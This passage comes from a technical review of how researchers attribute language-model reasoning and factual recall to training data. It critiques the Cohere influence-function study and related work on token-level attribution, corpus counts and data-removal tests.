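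Grosse and colleagues use one of two ways to define a document token's share of the influence. They divide the gradient by the position in the text where the update to the weights arises. The update at one position depends on all the earlier tokens through the forward pass and on the later ones through the backward pass. If attention heads gather information at punctuation marks, a comma can be assigned influence that comes from the sentence before it. Scores are also assigned to the token before the one the model is learning to predict. In a passage about "President George Washington" that influenced an answer about the first president, the high score often falls on the word before "George". Grosse and colleagues found the signs of individual token scores hard to interpret.

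The other way is to split the loss into one term per predicted token, as in the formula above. A token's share is then the effect of training the model to predict that token in that position. This has a clearer meaning, but it leaves out the token's role as context for later tokens.

Some work on attributing reasoning steps measures influence within the trace, not the influence of training data. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how the log-probability of each part of a trace depends on the parts before it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compares the final answers across 100 continuations that follow either a given sentence or one with a different meaning, and finds that the sentences that matter most tend to be about planning or backtracking. These methods can identify steps worth tracing, but they cannot show which documents the model learned them from.

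Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, traced each sentence of a completion to models rather than documents. They studied models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a stronger "teacher" model. For each sentence in the fine-tuned model's traces, they compared its probability under the teacher, the original model and the fine-tuned model. If a sentence was much more likely under the teacher than under the original model, they attributed it to the teacher. If those two models gave it similar probabilities and the fine-tuned model gave it a clearly different one, usually higher, they classed it as boosted by fine-tuning. On average, these two types made up more than 70 percent of the sentences.

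The same comparison would help with the Cohere study, whose completions came from instruction-tuned models. Scoring those completions with the base models as well would show which sentences the later training made more likely. If "First, let's evaluate" became far more likely and the line with the subtraction did not, pretraining documents would be a poor place to look for the source of that opening phrase.

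### Counting words in the corpus

Another approach is to count how often the relevant words or numbers occur in the training data, without using gradients. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this for arithmetic with GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, a public corpus. They asked it to multiply and add pairs of numbers below 100 without writing out any steps, and compared its accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers with that on the least frequent tenth.

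With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 36 percent of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was frequent in the pretraining data than when it was rare. This gap grew to 90 points when Razeghi and colleagues instead counted how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer. For addition, the model got 88 percent right, and the gap by first number was 17 points. With 16 examples, there was no gap in converting decades to years. The model got every conversion right, probably because the task only requires adding a zero.

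The result suggests that the model depended on having seen these particular numbers often, since someone who has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. But Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and there are other explanations. Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. The model may also represent frequent numbers more precisely, which would help it carry out a general procedure even if it had not stored any products. The Cohere study could not have shown whether its models did worse on rare numbers, because the numbers in its two-step sums ran from 0 to 20 and must all have been common.

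Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, apply counts to every token of a trace. Their method, STIM, takes the 20 tokens that the model finds most likely at a given point. It then counts how often each of them occurs in the pretraining corpus in a related context, and computes the Spearman correlation between the counts and the model's probabilities. This correlation is 1 if the two put the tokens in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Each token gets three scores, which differ in the context they use:

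- Local: the words immediately before the token. STIM finds the longest such run that occurs in the corpus followed by the token the model wrote, and counts how often each of the 20 candidates follows that run.
- Mid-range: the model's own answer so far. STIM finds the shortest stretch of it that is enough to make the model produce the token, picks the five most influential tokens in that stretch, and counts how often each candidate occurs near them.
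- Long-range: the prompt. STIM picks its five most influential tokens and counts in the same way.

STIM picks the influential tokens by perturbing the context and measuring how the model's prediction changes. Each token gets a local, a mid-range and a long-range score. The highest is the token's overall memorization score, and the context it comes from is the token's dominant source. In one example, a model asked to count the occurrences of "pitanga" in a list of fruit wrongly wrote that it was "appearing 5 times". The "5" scored 0.81 locally, because "appearing 5" is a common phrase in the corpus, and it scored 0.24 mid-range and 0.03 long-range.

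Li and colleagues ran OLMo 2 13B, whose corpus is public and indexed, on four tasks: school word problems, the bare formulas from those problems, counting fruit in a list, and capitalizing book titles. Each task also had an altered version with rarer inputs or an unusual format, such as numbers in base 2, longer lists of rarer fruit, or titles with only the last word capitalized.

For each version, they sampled 200 wrong answers. A separate model trained to rate reasoning steps found the first faulty step, and GPT-4o marked the tokens in it that caused the error. The table gives the model's accuracy with a chain of thought and the share of wrong tokens for which each source was dominant.

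| Task | Version | Accuracy | Local | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Standard | 82% | 67% | 13% | 20% |
| Word problems | Altered | 26% | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Formulas | Standard | 90% | 52% | 19% | 30% |
| Formulas | Altered | 39% | 44% | 25% | 30% |
| Counting | Standard | 43% | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| Counting | Altered | 19% | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Capitalizing | Standard | 27% | 65% | 14% | 21% |
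| Capitalizing | Altered | 53% | 65% | 19% | 17% |

According to the paper's summary, local memorization leads to 67 percent of wrong tokens. This figure is easy to misread as the share of errors that memorization causes. Every wrong token gets a dominant source, however low its scores, so each row adds up to 100 percent. The table shows which kind of context fits best, and if the three fitted equally well, each would get about a third.

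The overall score has a similar problem. With 20 candidates, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the highest of three such correlations would average about 0.2 by chance. The actual scores are higher, averaging 0.46 for word problems and 0.38 for capitalizing when Li and colleagues repeated those two tasks on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. But pretraining rewards a model for ranking common continuations above rare ones, so a good model should score fairly high even if it isn't reciting anything.

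The scores carry some information about errors. The highest-scoring token in a faulty step was one of the wrong tokens 31 percent of the time, against 14 percent for a token picked at random. For word problems the figures were 46 and 16 percent. However, wrong tokens in a calculation are probably mostly numbers, so picking a random number from the step would be a fairer comparison. Li and colleagues do not report one.

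They also found that correct steps had higher memorization scores than faulty ones on the standard tasks, but lower scores on the altered ones. They take this to mean that familiar patterns help with familiar problems and mislead the model on unusual ones. This is plausible, but the differences were slight in the smaller model, with 0.39 for correct steps against 0.36 for faulty ones on the standard tasks, and 0.44 against 0.47 on the altered ones.

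Corpus counts show association, not influence. A phrase's frequency may correlate with a token's probability because the model learned the token from that phrase, or because both reflect something else, such as small numbers being common everywhere. Unlike an influence score, a count doesn't estimate how the model would change if a document had more weight in training. But counts cover the whole corpus rather than a sample, and they apply to each token separately, including digits that barely affect the gradient of a whole trace.

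### Sentences and tokens in fine-tuning examples

Kou and colleagues used influence functions and split the training examples by sentence and by token. These examples came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. For the main experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 questions with long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Their measurement averaged over 100 correct completions, so the results do not trace any one step.

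To score a sentence, they deleted it from the example and subtracted the new influence score from the old one. Deletion also changes the context of everything after the sentence, so the result differs from the sum of the sentence's token scores. They focused on sentences in which the model looks for another approach after already reaching a correct answer, which other researchers often regard as overthinking. In the example they analysed, deleting these sentences lowered the influence on both mathematics and coding more than deleting the sentences in which the model checked its work.

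To test this, they had GPT-4o remove all such exploration from the training set and fine-tuned the model on the shortened traces. It scored 73.8 percent instead of 77.2 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 32.0 instead of 33.8 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The loss of 17 mathematics problems is reasonable support for the finding, though some of the loss could come from the cuts making the traces less coherent.

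The token-level analysis covered the 100 most influential examples and highlighted the top 5 percent of tokens. In mathematics, these were mostly connecting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore". In coding, they were headings, code-block markers and function definitions. The openings of traces, such as "Okay, so I", also ranked high.

The factor 1 − p in the gradient of the ordinary loss could explain why, in Kou and colleagues' analysis, models appear to learn to reason from connecting words rather than from calculations. A trained model is nearly certain of the digits that follow "101 * 100 is", but it could continue a finished sentence with "Wait" or any number of other words. The factor therefore shrinks the gradient much more for digits than for connecting words. Yu and colleagues corrected this effect by switching to log-odds, and Kou and colleagues would need to repeat their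 analysis with log-odds to show that the connecting words matter more than the arithmetic.

The scores also depended on the difficulty of the examples. Hard mathematics and coding problems had the most influence on mathematics, and easy coding problems had the most influence on coding. Kou and colleagues therefore replaced the easy mathematics problems in the training set with hard ones and the hard coding problems with easy ones, keeping the set the same size. They also tried the reverse. The table gives the percentage correct, including on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

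| Model | Training set | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7B | Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7B | Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14B | Original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14B | Harder mathematics, easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
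| 14B | Easier mathematics, harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

The main result is that accuracy on AIME 2024 doubled from 10 to 20 percent, but the test has only 30 problems, so the model went from 3 correct answers to 6. More than a third of the time, two equally good models would differ by at least 3 answers. The gain on LiveCodeBench, from 33.8 to 35.3 percent, is about 6 problems out of 400. The results with the reversed training set also partly contradict the explanation. On MATH500 and LiveCodeBench, it gave worse results than the original set, as predicted, but the 7B model did slightly better with it on both AIME tests, and the 14B model improved on AIME 2025 by the same amount as with the recommended set. The evidence that easier code helps coding is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that harder mathematics helps with competition problems.

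The rankings may also depend on which 100 problems were used. When Kou and colleagues used 50 problems instead, the new ranking of training examples correlated with the original at 0.70 for mathematics and 0.60 for coding. With 10 problems, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.51. Kou and colleagues describe the estimates as stable. But if the 50 problems were among the original 100, we would expect a correlation of about 0.71 even if the two halves of the 100 gave unrelated rankings, because half of the original average would be identical to the new one. If the 50 were drawn separately, the agreement is real but moderate.

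### Is arithmetic more like recall?

In the loss-curvature study that includes the sheep problem, Merullo and colleagues tested directly whether a model's calculations resemble its recall of facts. They used K-FAC to estimate how sharply the loss curves along different directions in the weights of OLMo-2 7B, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. Directions that the model uses for many texts should have high average curvature, because changing them hurts its predictions across those texts. A direction that it uses for only one memorized passage may have high curvature on that passage, but its average curvature is close to zero because the model doesn't use it for other texts.

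They then removed the flattest directions from the feed-forward weights of three late layers, keeping the sharpest ones that together accounted for 60 percent of the total curvature. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on several kinds of tasks.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning without numbers | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
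| Questions that need recalled facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Mathematics is thus closer to recalling facts than to logical reasoning, and the edit harmed it even more than it harmed recall. On the sheep problem, the edited model wrote the same chain of thought as the original model, word for word, including both products and the expression 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It could still set up the sum but not compute it correctly. The edit also lowered accuracy on a set of advanced mathematics questions from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while accuracy on the computer-science questions from the same test stayed at about 26 percent.

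Some of the contrast may come from the tasks. A wrong digit anywhere in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, but even a badly damaged model would answer about half of true-or-false questions about logical expressions correctly by chance.

A model that uses flat directions is not necessarily memorizing. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate with precise machinery that few other texts use, which would also look flat on average. Their results cannot distinguish between the two. The edit's effect on factual recall also varied. It barely changed accuracy on the most frequent types of facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent.

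This makes it hard to say that arithmetic is unlike retrieval, even if the overall pattern in the Cohere study is right. A model can learn from many documents how to set out a solution and still depend on narrow, fact-like associations to fill in the numbers. The sheep problem suggests a model can have one of these abilities without the other. Documents stating the results of two-step sums rarely ranked near the top for influence, but those rankings mostly reflect the text around the numbers.

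The curvature result is another reason to score the numbers separately. The influence formula gives more weight to flat directions, which arithmetic seems to use, so in principle it should be good at finding documents that support a calculation. But the formula can only amplify what is already in the completion's gradient, and a sum that the model is nearly certain of contributes almost nothing to that gradient.

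None of these studies scored pretraining documents against the separate steps of a trace. For the sheep problem, one could rank the same documents twice, once for the sentence that calculates how many sheep Charleston has and once for the log-odds of the total, 260, given the preceding steps. If worked ratio problems ranked highest for the sentence and pages containing 80 + 160 = 240 ranked highest for the total, the model would be following a learned procedure and retrieving a stored sum in the same answer.

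## Whether the questions or the measurement produce the contrast

The Cohere study concludes that a model uses its training data differently when it works out a sum and when it recalls the height of Everest. The argument has four steps:

1. Ruis and colleagues scored both kinds of question alike, using the same documents, the same curvature estimate for each model and the same measure, the log-probability of the whole completion.
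2. The scores for the two kinds of question differ.
3. Nothing apart from the need to reason or recall could have made them differ.
4. So the model uses its data differently for reasoning than for recall.

The third step is the weakest of the four. The study never states it outright, although the control queries are meant to support it.

The full-completion measure effectively covers different parts of the output for the two kinds of question. Nearly all the nats of a reasoned answer are in the trace, so for (7 - 4) * 7 the measure is close to the trace-only measure. A factual answer has no trace, so the measure is roughly the direct-answer measure. The study therefore changed the kind of question and the part of the output effectively measured at the same time, and neither set contains a query in which only one of them changed.

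At least four other things changed too:

- Length. The 7B model's solution to a slope problem can run to a dozen lines or more, while its answer about the chemical symbol for gold is one short sentence.
- Template text. "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses" can open the solution to any two-step sum. A factual answer mostly repeats the words of its own question.
- Token certainty. The digits in a trace are mostly copies or easy sums, so the model is nearly sure of them. It may be much less sure of a year or a name, and it got half of the factual questions wrong.
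- Rarity of the relevant documents. A great many pages do arithmetic with small numbers, but few give the year in which the Beinecke Library opened.

Template text could produce the correlations among reasoning queries, and token certainty could keep documents that state a sum out of the top ranks. Length and rarity mainly affect the size of the scores.

### Lower and steadier influence

For each query, Ruis and colleagues ranked the documents with positive scores and added up the influence per nat from the top of the ranking down to each percentile. At any percentile, the total is higher for most factual questions than for the reasoning questions. The factual totals also vary more between questions, and a few fall below the reasoning totals. Both differences are larger for the 35B model. The pattern is similar for documents with negative scores.

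The authors infer that the models rely less on each individual document when they reason. They also infer from the uneven factual totals that factual answers depend on specific, infrequent documents, which a random sample may or may not contain.

The researchers considered whether the unevenness arose because the 35B model's factual questions were more obscure. When they plotted only the prompts that both models had answered, the 35B's totals were still larger and more variable than the 7B's. They took this as a sign that the larger model learns more from each document. That may be right, but the two models' curvature estimates also differed, with the same damping but a coarser approximation for the 35B. A larger model also usually assigns higher probability to its words, so its totals are divided by fewer nats, which would raise them.

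The totals for the control queries are harder to fit into this account. Both the factual and the reasoning controls have much higher and more variable influence per nat than the reasoning questions. The paper takes this as support for its view, since it suggests that low, steady influence is tied to step-by-step reasoning and not to how the question looks. But the controls, like the reasoning questions, require no recall. One gives the Goat Nebula's name in the prompt and then asks for it. If influence per nat showed how much a model relies on particular documents for its knowledge, the controls should have had low totals. Instead their totals resemble those of the factual questions, and the obvious similarity between the two is a short completion, such as "There are 132 marbles in the jar."

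### What length alone would do

Neither the paper nor its appendices compare completions of matched length. The only adjustment for length is dividing by nats, and a simple model shows why that may not be enough.

Treat a completion as n separate nats. Suppose that a document's effects on successive nats are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The document's per-nat score is the average of these effects, so

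standard deviation of the per-nat score = σ / √n

A completion of 16 nats then has half the spread of one with 4 nats, and its total influence is lower too. If the scores follow a bell curve, the positive scores of N documents add up to about 0.4 N σ / √n, and the total down to any percentile shrinks in the same proportion. Long completions would therefore have lower totals at every percentile even if the model used its data in the same way. Their totals would also vary less, because some nats depend on a few documents and others on none, and averaging over more nats evens out these differences.

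Independence is an extreme assumption. A page that explains slopes presumably makes many tokens of a slope solution more likely at once. If a document's effects on any two nats have correlation ρ, then

variance of the per-nat score = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

If ρ is 0.2, the variance is 0.40 σ² for 4 nats and 0.25 σ² for 16 nats, so the longer completion's standard deviation is 79 percent of the shorter one's, compared with 50 percent if ρ is 0. Length has no effect only if ρ is 1. Nobody has measured ρ for these completions.

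The distribution of nats over tokens also matters. One token with probability 0.05 carries about 3 nats, and so do 150 tokens with probability 0.98 each. If a document's effect on the log-odds of each token is independent and has the same typical size s, the log-probability scales each effect by 1 − p, so the typical score per nat is about 0.32 s for the single token and 0.08 s for the 150, a quarter as large. A worked solution full of copied numbers and set phrases is more like the 150 tokens, and an uncertain name is more like the single one. One would therefore have to match the completions on the number of tokens and the probabilities the model assigned to them, as well as on nats.

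The same arithmetic has caused trouble on the document side. *LESS* (2024) selects fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. Each example's gradient is an average over its tokens, and this average tends to shrink as the completion gets longer. Selecting by dot products of gradients therefore gave short examples far too much weight and led to markedly worse models. *LESS* uses cosine similarity instead, which ignores the size of the gradients.

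The two kinds of question are also easy to tell apart by length. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) studies how a small Qwen model represents reasoning and factual recall internally. In a comparison of mathematics problems with factual questions, token count alone separated the two with about 96.5 percent accuracy. Strict matching by length left only 20 examples, so the study built a new set of 400 from four datasets. This was not an attribution study, but it shows that length can account for much of a contrast between mathematics and facts.

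It is unclear how much completion length contributes to the Cohere result, because the paper does not report how many nats each completion carries. Much of this could be settled with the existing scores, since factual completions and worked solutions both vary in length. One could plot total influence per nat against the number of tokens for the factual and control queries, then check whether the reasoning queries fall on the same curve or below it.

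### Steeper rankings for reasoning

One result does not fit the length model. Ruis and colleagues plotted the scores of the top 500 documents against their ranks on logarithmic axes and got roughly straight lines, so the score at rank r is roughly proportional to r^α. The more negative α is, the more the influence is concentrated in the first few documents.

| Model and outcome | α for reasoning questions | α for factual questions |
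|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct | -0.36 | -0.34 |
| 7B, incorrect | -0.33 | -0.34 |
| 35B, correct | -0.36 | -0.32 |
| 35B, incorrect | -0.38 | -0.34 |

For the 35B model, the reasoning rankings are slightly steeper, with α at -0.36 compared with -0.32. At -0.36, the top document scores about 9 times as high as the 500th, and the first 50 documents hold about 22 percent of the top 500's influence. At -0.32, the figures are about 7 times and 20 percent. For the 7B model, the difference disappears when right and wrong answers are pooled.

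The authors had expected the opposite, since retrieving a fact should depend on a few documents that state it. They suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread influence over many documents, and they note that the answer to a factual question often appears several times in the top 500 documents. They add that most of the corpus is web pages and news, which are more likely to help with facts than with calculating slopes, so relevant factual documents may continue further down the ranking.

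This is in tension with the claim that models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason. The two are compatible if "general" means that models draw on the same documents for many questions, as the correlations suggest, and not that they draw on many documents for each question. But the paper's introduction proposes that generalisable reasoning should draw on a broad range of documents, each contributing a little, and the steeper rankings are evidence against that breadth.

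Noise may also explain the steepness. The steepest reasoning ranking for the 35B model, at -0.45, has a page about a lunar eclipse at the top. The paper argues that noise should affect factual and slope questions equally. That holds only if the ratio of noise to real influence is the same in both groups, but the reasoning questions have lower scores, so noise may account for a larger share of those scores.

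The length model predicts the steepness of the rankings poorly. If every document's score were an average of many independent effects of the same typical size, the scores would follow a bell curve, and the top document out of 5 million would score only about 1.4 times as high as the 500th. The actual ratio is several times that. Differences in the size of the documents' gradients could account for the steepness in general, but they would affect both kinds of question and so would not make the reasoning rankings steeper than the others. Some documents probably push many tokens of a solution in the same direction, as one would expect of a page that teaches the method or one that shares the solution's layout.

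### Documents outside the sample

The rankings cover 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the corpus. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their results could support the opposite conclusion. The model might retrieve stored solutions from documents so rare that the sample contains none of them. The scores would then be low because the sampled documents hardly matter.

They give three reasons to think this unlikely. First, the influential documents are intuitively relevant to the questions, and the sample contains the answers to many steps without those answers being influential. Second, the correlations within a task are highly significant. Third, the results do not hold for control queries that look similar but need no reasoning. They add that a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

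The first reason is weaker than it looks. Digits that the model predicts with near certainty barely affect the scores, so a page stating 7 - 4 = 3 could rank low even if the model had learned the sum from it. The correlations and controls are evidence only about documents in the sample, and they would look the same if more important documents lay outside it.

The remark about small numbers is much stronger, and a rough calculation supports it. The paper does not give the size of the corpus, but if it had a trillion tokens, the sample would cover one document in 400. If k documents in the corpus are decisive for a question, the sample misses them all with probability of about e^(−k/400). If each of the study's 60 different reasoning questions depends on its own k documents, the chance that the sample misses the decisive ones for every question is about e^(−60k/400), or e^(−0.15k). That is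 22 percent for k = 10, 5 percent for k = 20, and about 3 in 10 million for k = 100. So the objection works only if each question depends on about ten documents in a trillion tokens. Simple sums are far more common than that, and the paper cites earlier work showing that models usually have to see a text often before they memorise it.

A milder version of the objection also fails. If each question had 40 decisive documents, the sample would contain at least one for about 6 of the 60 questions. Those questions should have unusually high influence, but the totals for reasoning questions vary little. The objection is stronger for factual questions, where the authors attribute the uneven totals to chance in which documents were sampled.

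### Form and content in controlled tests

Two evaluations from 2026 test directly what gradient-based scores respond to, by varying one property at a time.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied the task and the answer format separately. They rewrote the questions of five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code, in seven answer formats. Two formats require a judgement (True/False or Yes/No), four require a choice among four labelled options, and one requires a short piece of JSON. Any two of the resulting 35 datasets could share a task, a type of format, both or neither. For 64 examples from each dataset, they calculated the gradient of the loss on the answer, then measured the average cosine similarity between the gradients of examples from different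 datasets.

Gradients within a dataset are noisy, which lowers the cosine between datasets. The correction was to divide the average cosine between two datasets by the square root of the product of their internal cosines. For instance, if two datasets had internal cosines of 0.2 and 0.45 and an average cosine of 0.12 with each other, the corrected value would be 0.12 / √0.09, or 0.4.

Datasets with different tasks but the same type of format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. Datasets with the same task but different types of format had a corrected cosine of about 0, no closer than datasets that shared neither. This held for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from several families, and from early in pretraining to the finished chat models. The examples selected by the LESS method showed the same bias. For a target benchmark with lettered options, single-letter answers were 3.7 times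 as common in the selection as in the pool, although the pool had no examples from the benchmark.

This is the clearest evidence that format can overwhelm content, but it does not apply directly to the Cohere rankings. Kim and colleagues scored completions that contain no reasoning. When a school mathematics problem has the answer "B", the loss covers one letter, so its gradient can carry little information about the arithmetic. They also compared plain gradients, whereas the inverse curvature in EK-FAC shrinks directions shared by a lot of text, probably including many related to format. It is uncertain how much this helps, because Yu and colleagues found that short texts imitating the form of the query still made EK-FAC worse at finding the right documents.

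The Cohere study also contains some evidence against format as the explanation. Most of its factual answers restate the question and supply the answer in a sentence or two, yet their scores hardly correlate, which suggests that loosely similar form is not enough to produce a correlation. The slope solutions match each other far more closely, down to whole sentences, so format could still explain their correlation.

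In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger and colleagues instead chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained two models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that contain it. They then kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these queries, the removed sentences must have made the difference, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

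For grammar, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the construction varied widely. It was up to 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars", up to 51 percent for two other constructions, and up to 30 percent for reflexives such as "hurt himself". Many of the remaining sentences contained part of the construction. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

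The results for facts were worse. The model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia learned 20.5 percent of the facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten places, and removing the supporting sentences lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. For the facts that did depend on the removed sentences, 19 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences under K-FAC mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France, and 66 percent mentioned only one. Some of the sentences that mention only one entity may be real influences, because for less common entities the removed part also included such sentences. However, about 22 percent of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which points to an artefact. Sindlinger and colleagues explain this by the scaling of every gradient to length one, which gives a single mention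 a lot of weight in a very short text. The same scaling kept the LESS method from favouring short examples, but here it seems to have favoured them.

These models are tiny next to Command R, and neither evaluation includes a chain of thought, but the result for facts still matters for the Cohere argument. Even when a model demonstrably needed certain sentences to learn a fact, few of the highest-ranked sentences stated it. So if documents stating the result of a sum rarely rank high, it is risky to conclude that the model does not retrieve that result. The contrast in the Cohere study remains, since answers to factual questions turned up much more often than answers to reasoning questions, but finding none for the 35B model's reasoning questions does not mean that retrieval plays no part.

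The scores also reflect more than vocabulary. Dai and colleagues compared the most influential sentences for a grammatical construction with random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The influential sentences did not contain the full construction, but they met some of its structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones. Their scores for shared words were only 15 to 33 percent higher. The comparison between reasoning and facts lacks this kind of control for length.

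### Crossing the questions with the measurements

To separate the two explanations directly, one can vary the kind of question and the placement of the measurement independently. This would require sums and facts that the model can handle both with and without a written trace. The model could be asked for (7 - 4) * 7 once with steps and once with only the number. The factual questions would need to invite an intermediate step, as does asking for the height of the highest mountain in Nepal. The model can give the height at once, or first write that the mountain is Everest.

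Each question then has four parts to score:

- the numerals and names in the trace that carry content, such as the 3 in "7 - 4 = 3" or "Everest";
- the connecting text of the trace, such as "Now, let's multiply the result by 7";
- the final answer, given the trace;
- the answer when the model writes no trace.

The first three scores add up to the full-completion score, so the whole completion does not need its own. If memory can hold about 80 query gradients, one pass through the documents could cover 20 questions, ten of each kind. Ideally, the numerals would also have a second score based on log-odds, which would reduce the number of questions further.

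The two explanations agree about the cases that the Cohere study covered, which are long solutions to sums and short answers about facts. They disagree about the others:

| Part that receives a score | Prediction if the kind of question matters | Prediction if the measurement matters |
|---|---|---|
| A sum, answered without a trace | Documents that teach the operation rank high for many different sums | Documents that state the result rank high, with little overlap between sums |
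| The numerals in a sum's trace | Documents that teach the operation rank high | Documents that state the individual steps rank high |
| The connecting text in a fact's trace | Little overlap between facts | Strong overlap between facts that the model explains in the same layout |
| A fact's trace and a sum's trace of equal length | The sum has lower and steadier influence per nat | No difference in size or steadiness |

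A mixed result is quite possible. For example, the connecting text might show similar patterns for both kinds of question, while the patterns for numerals and names differ. That would support the idea that the model uses procedural knowledge to word a solution, but it would leave open how the model gets its numbers.

If the model is unlikely to give the right answer to a sum without writing its steps, the scores for that direct answer describe an output it would rarely produce. This should mostly not be a problem for sums as small as those in the Cohere study, but it might be for calculating slopes.

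Searches found no study that had run this design, though several have run parts of it. Yu and colleagues tested each of two invented tasks, recalling a value and applying a rule, with both log-probability and log-odds. Under the ordinary loss, EK-FAC found a larger share of the documents that taught a value than of those that taught a rule. Every answer was a single token, though, and the models wrote no traces. Kim and colleagues crossed task and format, again only for short answers. Kou and colleagues studied long traces on mathematics and code but used a single measure for the model's whole answer.

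### What the control queries can stand in for

Until someone runs the crossed design, the control queries come closest to measuring the answer apart from the reasoning. Once the trace is finished, the model only has to repeat the 21 it contains, just as the control about the slope of -22 only requires it to repeat the number in the prompt. The control queries and the answer-given-trace measure therefore both show which documents make a model likely to copy a result already in its context. If the scores for a slope question came mostly from this copying, they should resemble the scores for the slope controls. The correlation between them averages only 0.05, which supports the view that the trace dominates the full-completion score.

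The controls only partly substitute for the answer-given-trace measure. They were scored on the whole completion, whereas that measure would cover only the few tokens of the answer. Some of the wording in the completions is not copied. The 35B model, for example, answered one control with a short lesson on what a slope is. The context also differs, because the result in a control comes from the user's prompt, while after a trace it comes from the model's own working, in a layout that leads up to it. Finally, the controls are separate questions, ten of each kind for each model, so they cannot show how the score for one question divides between its trace and its answer.

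The factual question about Everest and its control about Wirtu on the planet Zog call for nearly the same sentence, but only the Everest question requires the model to recall the name and height. Subtracting the control's scores from the Everest question's, document by document, would come close to isolating recall, because length and template text are nearly equal. Ruis and colleagues have both sets of scores for the same 5 million documents. The reasoning questions have no such pair, because a control with the answer in the prompt removes the steps as well as the need to work them out. A closer match would put a complete worked solution in the prompt and ask the model to write it out again. The completion would then have the same length, layout and digits as the original, but the model would only have to copy them.

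## Tests that change the training data

An influence score estimates how a model's outputs would change if the model were trained again with more or less weight on a given document. In practice, researchers can test this by removing the top-ranked documents and checking whether the model gets worse at a skill, or by adding similar documents and checking whether it gets better. Removal shows whether a model trained on this corpus needed those documents. Addition shows whether such documents can teach the skill, which they may do even if a particular model learned it from other documents.

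Neither test has been run on the Cohere rankings. Ruis and colleagues wanted to retrain a 7B model on part of its pretraining data, but that would have taken too much compute, so they tested their method on fine-tuning data instead.

### Removing fine-tuning examples

They ran the same test on three datasets. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, scored each fine-tuning example for its influence on 50 validation items, and removed the k examples with the highest scores. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on the remaining data, five times for each k, with the data in a different order each time. For comparison, they removed k random examples, or the k that a method called TracIn ranked highest. With only one checkpoint of the model, TracIn is the dot product of two gradients, with no correction for curvature.

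The first dataset was Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and the model was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) was 22.15 after removing 300 random training examples, 22.45 after removing 300 selected with TracIn, and 23.05 after removing 300 selected with influence functions. The gap between 22.15 and 23.05 is only about 0.04 nats per token, but it is many times the variation between runs.

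The paper describes its second experiment as removing the examples with the most negative influence. However, the random baseline is 27.40 at k = 50, compared with 22.09 in the first experiment, and it falls as k grows. This would make sense if k were the number of examples kept, as the caption hints. In that case, the experiment is a small addition test in which GPT-2 learned more from 50 examples selected using influence functions (25.96) than from 50 random ones (27.40).

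The accuracy results come from the other two datasets, DROP and RACE. DROP contains questions about a passage, some of which require adding, subtracting or counting, and RACE is a multiple-choice reading test. The model was an older one from Cohere with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 8,000 examples for DROP and 10,000 for RACE. The table gives the share of the 50 questions that the model answered correctly.

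| Dataset | Examples removed | Random | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 500 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DROP | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DROP | 1,500 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| DROP | 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RACE | 1,500 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| RACE | 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| RACE | 2,500 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

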